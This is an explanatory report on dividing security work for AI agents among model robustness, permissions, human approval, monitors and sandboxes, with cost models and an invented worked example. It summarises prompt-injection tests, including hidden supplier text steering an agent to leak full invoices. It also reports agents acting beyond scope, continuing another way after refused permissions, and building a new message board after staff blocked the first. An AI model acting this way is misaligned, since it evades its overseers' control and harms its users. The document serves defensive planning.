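The strongest evidence that work on the model itself reduces harm comes from tests of prompt injection. Wang and colleagues rebuilt twelve public injection exploits, and the five models they tested caused harm in only 2 of 180 sessions. The planted text reached the model in 108 of the 166 sessions with logs, so luck doesn't explain the result. They later reran eight of the exploits with added detail. Five of the eight succeeded against the older GPT-4.1-mini, and no more than four succeeded against any of the five newer models.

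Other tests support the same conclusion. The Decoder reports that, in a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attackers who made 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an evaluation that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. An average of 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no additional safeguards, and 19.03% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol with full access. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) says that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, meaning the tests no longer distinguish good models from better ones.

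However, models differ in how well they resist attacks. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark covering several model families, found that 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average, but 41.9% succeeded against one of Google's cheaper models. A company that chooses a cheap model to handle large volumes of mail may benefit little from recent progress in resistance.

How often attacks succeed also depends on the agent's environment. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 57.1% even with safeguards. An attacker who can send unlimited emails can keep trying, so a low success rate per attempt offers less protection than it seems to.

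*I-HITL* (2026) tested ten models and found that no attack succeeded against the Claude models, but a spending-cap attack succeeded at least once against seven of the ten. It recommends using the latest models where possible but not basing security on their resistance to attacks, because new attacks keep appearing.

Newer models may also make fewer mistakes when nobody is attacking. Wang and colleagues later tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, which caused harm in 12% of sessions with a hazard, compared with 15% to 35% for the five earlier models on the same 63 rebuilds. It avoided five kinds of harm that at least four of the others had repeated. The improvement is smaller than the one for prompt injection, and it still leaves much harm that permissions could prevent.

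### When a permitted action is a mistake

External limits on an agent are weakest when it is authorised to take the harmful action. In one of the rebuilt incidents, a user asked an agent to reorganise some folders in Apple's iCloud, which can keep a file online and leave an empty placeholder on the computer. The agent copied the placeholders and then deleted the originals. OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code both repeated the mistake in all three of their sessions. The task required permission to move and delete files, so restricting access enough to prevent the harm would also have prevented the work. A backup or a warning that the files were empty would have helped.

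Agents also take smaller steps that nobody requested. *OverAct* (2026) measures tool calls beyond those a task needs. In a sample of 100 sessions with such calls, annotators put themselves in the user's place and judged 71.2% of the extra calls unwanted and 11.8% wanted. The annotators hadn't made the requests, so real users might object to fewer calls. An access check would allow many of these calls because it checks whether the agent has permission, not whether the user wants the action.

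*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a study of how software practitioners handle agents' permission requests. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent changed others as well. Limiting access to that project would have prevented this, but somebody would have had to set a new limit for each task. Another interviewee refused several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals.

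A harmful result can also come from several harmless steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, so the problem is visible only in the file's history.

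One proposed control is a monitor that records which data went into each file. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and when it could also block actions, it reduced one agent's completed violations from 43.3% to 5.0%. Controls outside the agent can therefore catch some mistakes that ordinary access rules miss. The monitor still needs a clear rule to enforce, such as "summary totals only", which the user who asked for tidier folders did not provide.

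### Do real people approve as carefully as a simulated user?

The simulated user in Wang and colleagues' tests approved only actions that the task had asked for, but real people are less consistent. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default, with some choosing more than one answer. A third also said they had become less careful over time.

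People pay more attention when more is at stake. In the same survey, 76.6% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 56.1% said they would never grant full administrator rights. But one interviewee with a three-hour deadline described reading nothing and shipping the result once it worked.

These answers come from volunteers describing their own behaviour, and they may well flatter it. For instance, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, many more than said they read the requests carefully. The survey also can't show how many harmful requests people approve. Three experiments measured something closer to that:

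- Anthropic replaced one prompt in a coding session with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run.
- Hossain and colleagues showed volunteers a mixture of safe and unsafe requests, using four different designs of prompt.
- Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day that included seven actions outside its task.

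| Experiment | People deciding | Harmful or out-of-scope requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | 86% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 20 volunteers | 55% |
| Hossain and colleagues, prompt stating the consequence | 20 volunteers | 24% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 participants | 40% |

The experiments differ too much to combine into a single estimate. Anthropic's testers had no code of their own at risk, and the company was promoting an alternative to manual approval. Some of Yan's participants may have liked the extra actions, since 30 of the 34 approved a phone call to the airport. Even so, every group approved a substantial share of requests that a perfect reviewer would have refused. An approval can also cover more than the person realises, as with the bug-fixing assistant that IBM tested. The zero harm under simulated confirmation is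 therefore best read as the most that approval can achieve.

Fatigue is one reason people approve dangerous commands. Anthropic's testers blocked about 17% of them early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In real use of Claude Code, people approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. They may find plans easier to judge or have stronger opinions about them. Either way, asking people to approve fewer, larger decisions seems more promising than asking them to approve every command.

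The wording of a request also affects whether people approve unsafe actions. The best prompt in Hossain and colleagues' study repeated the user's original restriction and stated what the action would do, given everything that had happened before. It cut unsafe approvals by more than half compared with an ordinary prompt, much as stating the consequence helped the models in Wang and colleagues' experiments. It also doubled the typical decision time, from 16 to 33 seconds, and slightly reduced approval of safe requests. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the added information. People shown the same facts in a plain log approved 32.5% of unsafe requests, and the study was too small to show that the best prompt's layout made a difference.

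Yan's participants mostly didn't set advance rules in a way that could reduce fatigue. Those who could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, which put the decision off until the agent was already working. They then approved two thirds of the out-of-scope actions they were asked about. The share of overreach they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who were asked to approve each action individually.

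Anthropic's alternative is to have a second model review each action, and it has made this the default for many Claude Code users. The reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers, and its performance didn't decline as sessions grew longer. The experiment didn't measure how many harmless commands it would have blocked. The reviewer operates outside the agent, as the systems-security position recommends, but it is still a model and can be wrong. When Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the reviewer, it missed 7% of the attacks even after Anthropic had strengthened it. For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions.

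## How can an organisation work out its own split?

An organisation can estimate how much expected loss another hour of work on each control would prevent, then put the hour where the estimate is highest. The arithmetic is simple, but good inputs are harder to get. Some are easy to measure, though, and the answer usually depends on only a few of them.

The first step is a list of loss paths, the separate ways in which an agent could cost the organisation money. An attacker exploiting a flawed package is one path, and the agent deleting live records with a valid password is another. The expected loss over a year is

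*E* = Σ *fᵢ* × *pᵢ* × *dᵢ*

where *i* numbers the paths and Σ means adding up the results for all of them. For each path, *f* is how many times a year the danger arises, *p* is the chance that it does harm on each occasion, and *d* is the damage in dollars when it does.

Each control lowers at least one of these numbers. Taking a server off the public internet lowers *f* for outside attacks, patching lowers *p* for one flaw, and a working backup lowers *d* for deletions. The easy gains on any control eventually run out, so each further hour spent on it saves less. The split is right when the last hour spent on each control in use saves the same amount, and an hour spent on any unused control would save no more than that.

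### How much is one path worth?

The standard model of security spending comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. It covers a firm deciding how much more to spend on protecting one set of information, such as a customer list. The symbols are:

- *λ*, the dollar loss if a breach occurs
- *t*, the probability that somebody attempts a breach
- *L*, the potential loss, equal to *t* × *λ*
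- *v*, the vulnerability, meaning the probability that an attempt succeeds if the firm spends nothing more
- *z*, the extra dollars the firm spends
- *S*(*z*, *v*), the probability that an attempt succeeds after the firm has spent *z*.

With no extra spending, the expected loss is *vL*. Spending *z* brings a net benefit of [*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)]*L* − *z*, which is the loss prevented minus the cost. The firm should stop at the amount *z*\* where one more dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss:

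−*S*_z(*z*\*, *v*) × *L* = 1

Here *S*_z is the rate at which *S* changes as spending rises. A firm that reaches this point on every path also has the right split, because the last dollar spent on each path saves one dollar. If its budget is too small for that, the firm should still divide its spending so that the last dollar saves the same amount on every path, which will be more than one dollar.

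Gordon and Loeb make three assumptions about *S*. First, information with no vulnerability stays safe whatever the firm spends. Second, spending nothing leaves the vulnerability at *v*. Third, each extra dollar reduces the chance of a breach by less than the dollar before, but enough spending can bring that chance as close to zero as the firm likes. They also assume a single threat, no fixed costs, a loss that is not catastrophic and a firm that cares only about average results.

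For two broad families of *S*, they prove that *z*\* is always less than *vL*/*e*, where *e* is about 2.718. The firm should therefore never spend more than about 37% of the expected loss, and should often spend much less. In one example, *L* is $400,000, every attempt succeeds if the firm spends nothing more, and spending $100,000 would halve the chance of success. The best amount to spend is $100,000, which is 25% of the expected loss.

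The 37% limit does not hold for every *S*. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* constructs a case that meets all the original assumptions but justifies spending up to 50% of the expected loss. Relaxing one technical condition raises this to nearly 100%. According to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a later paper on the model, Lelarge and Baryshnikov have shown that the limit holds for many other forms of *S*. But Willemson points out that there is no reason to assume that any function in the original two families describes a real system. The limit also applies to the total spent against a loss, so a company can't use it to decide how to divide its budget between containers and credentials.

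A less famous result is more useful for that. In the second family, protecting highly vulnerable information is so expensive that the firm should sometimes spend nothing on it. With an *L* of $400,000 and one assumption about how productive spending is, extra protection is worth buying only when *v* is between about 0.1 and 0.7. Gordon and Loeb give the example of a firm trying to sell a business unit. The news could leak through so many employees and contacts that monitoring them all might cost more than it saves. An agent that reads email from anyone may have a similar problem. Keeping all hostile text away from it could be hopeless, but limiting what it can do might cost little.

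### When the weakest point decides

Several teams usually protect an agent, and the benefit of one team's work can depend on what the others do. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* distinguishes three cases by comparing a system to a city's defences. If the strength of the wall depends on the builders' total effort, everyone's work helps. In the weakest-link case, the wall varies in height and the enemy climbs it at the lowest point, so only that point matters. If the city has several walls, only the highest one matters.

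Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be the effort of two teams, and let *P* be the probability that the system holds, which rises with effort. In the weakest-link case this probability is *P*(min(*x*₁, *x*₂)), where min means the smaller of the two. If team *i* gains *bᵢ* when the system holds and pays *cᵢ* for each unit of effort, it chooses *xᵢ* to maximise

*bᵢ* × *P*(min(*x*₁, *x*₂)) − *cᵢxᵢ*

Suppose one team is willing to put in eight hours a week and the other only three. The first team gains nothing by going beyond three, because an attacker would attack the part the second team neglects. The team with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost therefore determines the security of the whole system. When teams' costs differ, adding more teams makes the system less reliable, because one of them is more likely to have a very low ratio.

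Varian shows that making teams pay for failures is generally not enough to fix this. There has to be a standard of due care, and only teams that fall below it should pay. A company could apply the same idea by setting minimum requirements for every team that builds or runs part of an agent.

The weakest-link case fits a deliberate attacker who can choose among several routes to the same data, but not most accidents. An agent that is about to wipe the wrong table isn't looking for the weakest control, so removing that hazard prevents a loss even if other hazards remain.

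This difference also affects how far a company can trust its estimated savings. Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, model a defender who must divide money between the two dangers. Stronger defences can discourage attackers by making an attack less profitable, but they can also lead attackers to try harder to make up for the lower chance of success. Because attackers respond to defences and storms do not, the true saving from a defence against attack can be higher or lower than a simple calculation suggests. Agents fall somewhere between attackers and storms. Most of their accidents involve no search for a way around a control, but OpenAI's agents built a new message board after staff had blocked the first.

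### Why controls change each other's value

Patching a dependency closes one path, but a sandbox can limit the damage from a malicious package, a planted instruction or the agent's own mistake, so an hour spent on it may lower several terms in the sum at once. *Trade-offs between target hardening and overarching protection* (Haphuriwat and Bier, 2011) studies the same kind of choice for physical targets. *Defending against terrorism, natural disaster, and all hazards* (Hausken, Bier and Zhuang, 2009) includes defences that work against both attacks and disasters, and narrow credentials are a defence of this kind.

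The savings from controls on the same attack path overlap. If a patch halves the chance of a break-in and a sandbox halves the damage, each alone saves half of the expected loss, but together they save three quarters. A company that added the two savings would wrongly conclude that it had removed the whole loss. It needs to recalculate the expected loss after each piece of work.

Other controls do little until a company has all of them. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) assesses an OpenClaw agent that handles customer support for a small booking platform. A malicious customer hides instructions in an email attachment, hoping to make the agent send out other customers' records. The attack has two steps, misleading the agent and getting the data out. The method sets the likelihood of each step to that of its easiest route, and the likelihood of the whole attack to that of the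 less likely step, since the attacker needs both.

A sandbox with no network access blocked a command that sends data to an outside server. But data could still leak through the agent's email tool, which ran outside the sandbox, or through an image link in a chat reply, which carried data out when the chat program loaded it. The risk therefore stayed at 9, or "very high". Adding a list of permitted email recipients and removing suspicious links from replies lowered it to 3, or "moderate". Assessing the sandbox by itself would have shown no reduction in risk, even though the final result depended on it.

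Van hamme and colleagues also examine a case with no attacker, in which the agent writes a faulty database command and corrupts customers' bookings. A read-only database role alone cut the risk score from 6 to 3. The scores come from expert judgement on three-level scales, so this drop does not mean that the expected loss halved.

Comparing the savings from a single hour of work on each control can mislead when controls depend on each other, or when a control does nothing until it is finished, as with some credential systems. In either case, a company should work out the saving from the whole package of work and divide it by the total hours.

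### A worked example with invented numbers

Every number in this example is invented. A company runs an agent that maintains its internal software and can reach the production database. The company has identified two loss paths.

| Loss path | Times a year (*f*) | Chance of harm (*p*) | Damage (*d*) | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker exploits a dependency | 2 | 10% | $300,000 | $60,000 |
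| Agent deletes live data with valid credentials | 20 | 5% | $80,000 | $80,000 |

It is considering three controls, each of which would take 20 engineer-hours:

- **Patching** cuts the chance that an attacker succeeds by 60%.
- **Scoped credentials** cut the chance of a deletion by 75%. They also reduce the damage from an exploited dependency by 20%, because an attacker who takes over the agent can reach less.
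- **Behaviour testing**, including the changes to prompts and warnings that follow from it, cuts the chance of a deletion by 30%.

Scoped credentials would save 75% of $80,000 plus 20% of $60,000, which is $72,000, or $3,600 per hour. The table gives this figure for each control in three situations. The last column assumes the company has done none of the work yet.

| Control | Saving per hour at the start | After scoping credentials | If the agent runs untrusted code |
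|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | $1,800 | $1,440 | $9,000 |
| Scoped credentials | $3,600 | Done | $6,000 |
| Behaviour testing | $1,200 | $300 | $1,200 |

The next hour is best spent on credentials. Finishing that work cuts the expected loss from deletions to $20,000, so testing then saves a quarter of what it would have saved at the start. Patching loses less of its value and comes next. Testing after that still saves $300 per hour of work, so it is worth doing if an engineer's hour costs $150. The company would then have reason to do all three, and the order matters only if it runs out of time or wants the savings sooner.

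Now suppose the company lets the agent download and run code from strangers' repositories. Hostile code gets more chances to exploit a flaw, so attempts rise from two a year to ten and the expected loss on that path rises to $300,000. Patching now ranks first, ahead of credentials. The savings from testing stay the same because the risk of an accidental deletion hasn't changed.

Isolation would become more valuable too. If 40 hours of work on a sandbox cut the damage from an exploited dependency by 80%, the saving per hour of work would be $1,200 in the original case and $6,000 with untrusted code. So the same company could be right to put permissions first one month and infrastructure first the next, after a single change in what its agent does.

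The example covers only one year, which makes credentials look worse than they would over a longer period. Patching takes hours of work every year because people keep finding new flaws, while a well-designed set of credentials may need only occasional upkeep.

### Replacing the invented numbers

**Near misses.** When a permission check refuses a deletion, the company should record the command and the task that led to it. The number of harmful attempts in a year is an estimate of *f* × *p*, so the company doesn't need to estimate the two separately. Before narrowing its agent's access, a company can record what the narrower rules would have blocked. This also shows which legitimate tasks the rules would interrupt.

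A few months without a harmful attempt is weak evidence that attempts are rare. If they occur independently at a steady rate, a log with none in three months is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as about 12 a year, compared with the one a year assumed in the example.

**Rerunning known incidents** helps estimate *p*, the chance that an agent does harm when it meets a hazard. Wang and colleagues released their replications as a benchmark, which a company can rerun whenever it considers a new model. A full pass cost less than $50 with each of the five main models. Some results may be missing, though. In their test of Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies in 30 of the replications.

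The standard three sessions are enough to notice a large change between models but not to estimate a rate. In a replication where an agent edited a wiki without approval, GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in 1 of 3 sessions (95% confidence interval about 6% to 79%) and later in 12 of 30 (about 25% to 58%). A company should therefore run extra sessions for the few hazards that could change its decision.

An organisation should also rebuild hazards from its own systems, since results depend so heavily on the environment. Wang and colleagues report a total cost of $1.75 per replication with an automated builder, although the staff time needed to check that it resembles the real system would cost far more. To check quickly whether a test works, they run a cheap model told to follow every instruction it reads. If even that model does no harm, the test may never expose an agent to the hazard. This check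 flagged 44 of the 51 replications in which none of the five main models had caused harm, but only 6 of the 55 in which the evidence supported the reported cause.

A tester can check the sandbox by trying, from inside the agent's container, to contact an outside server, read another session's files, reach shared services and use the agent's credentials to delete a dummy table. The tester should also try every tool that runs outside the container, because the sandbox did not cover email and chat in the booking-platform case. If an attempt succeeds, the company should not count on the sandbox to reduce damage by that route. Blocked attempts show only that the routes the tester tried are closed.

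**Recovery drills.** Restoring a copy of the production database shows how long an outage would last and how much recent data the company would lose. Combining these with the cost of an hour's downtime gives a reasonable estimate of *d* for a deletion. The drill is of little use for estimating *d* for data theft, because restoring a backup doesn't remove the thief's copy.

### Which guesses change the answer?

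Some inputs will still be guesses after this work, mainly how often serious attackers will try, how much a rare disaster would cost, and how much a control will reduce harm if nobody has installed it yet. Published incident counts can't settle the first, because they don't give a rate of attack. Expected loss is the product of *f*, *p* and *d*, so if each could be wrong by a factor of two, the result could be wrong by a factor of eight.

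A company can work out how wrong a guess must be to change the order. In the example, patching overtakes credentials once attackers make more than five attempts a year. The original guess was two, and few companies could rule out five. If the company had only 20 hours and chose credentials when the true number of attempts was ten, it would give up $60,000 of savings a year. Checking the logs for attempted attacks before choosing would be well worth a few hours.

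The comparison between credential scoping and testing is more dependable. Both mainly reduce deletions, so an error in the estimated frequency or cost of deletions affects both. With the assumed reductions and equal hours, scoping gives the better return regardless of how often deletions happen or how much they cost. Testing would give the better return only if scoping took more than 60 hours, three times the estimate.

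However, this depends on the agent not needing the dangerous access. Suppose its job is to delete old customer records, so that narrower credentials would prevent only 10% of wrongful deletions instead of 75%. They would then save $1,000 an hour, less than either patching or testing. The effect of narrower credentials is therefore worth estimating more carefully than most of the other guesses. A company can do this by going through past wrongful deletions and near misses and working out what share narrower credentials would have stopped. In the original example, credentials stay in first place as long as that share is above 30%.

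Very large losses need separate treatment. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophes because a firm facing ruin would reasonably pay more than the average loss to avoid it. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a $50 million loss adds only $50,000 to the yearly total, less than either path in the example, but the loss could put a small company out of business. The total also omits harm to other people unless the company must pay for it or chooses to count it. If a company's agents might attack outsiders, as OpenAI's did, leaving out the victims' losses would understate the value of isolation and monitoring.
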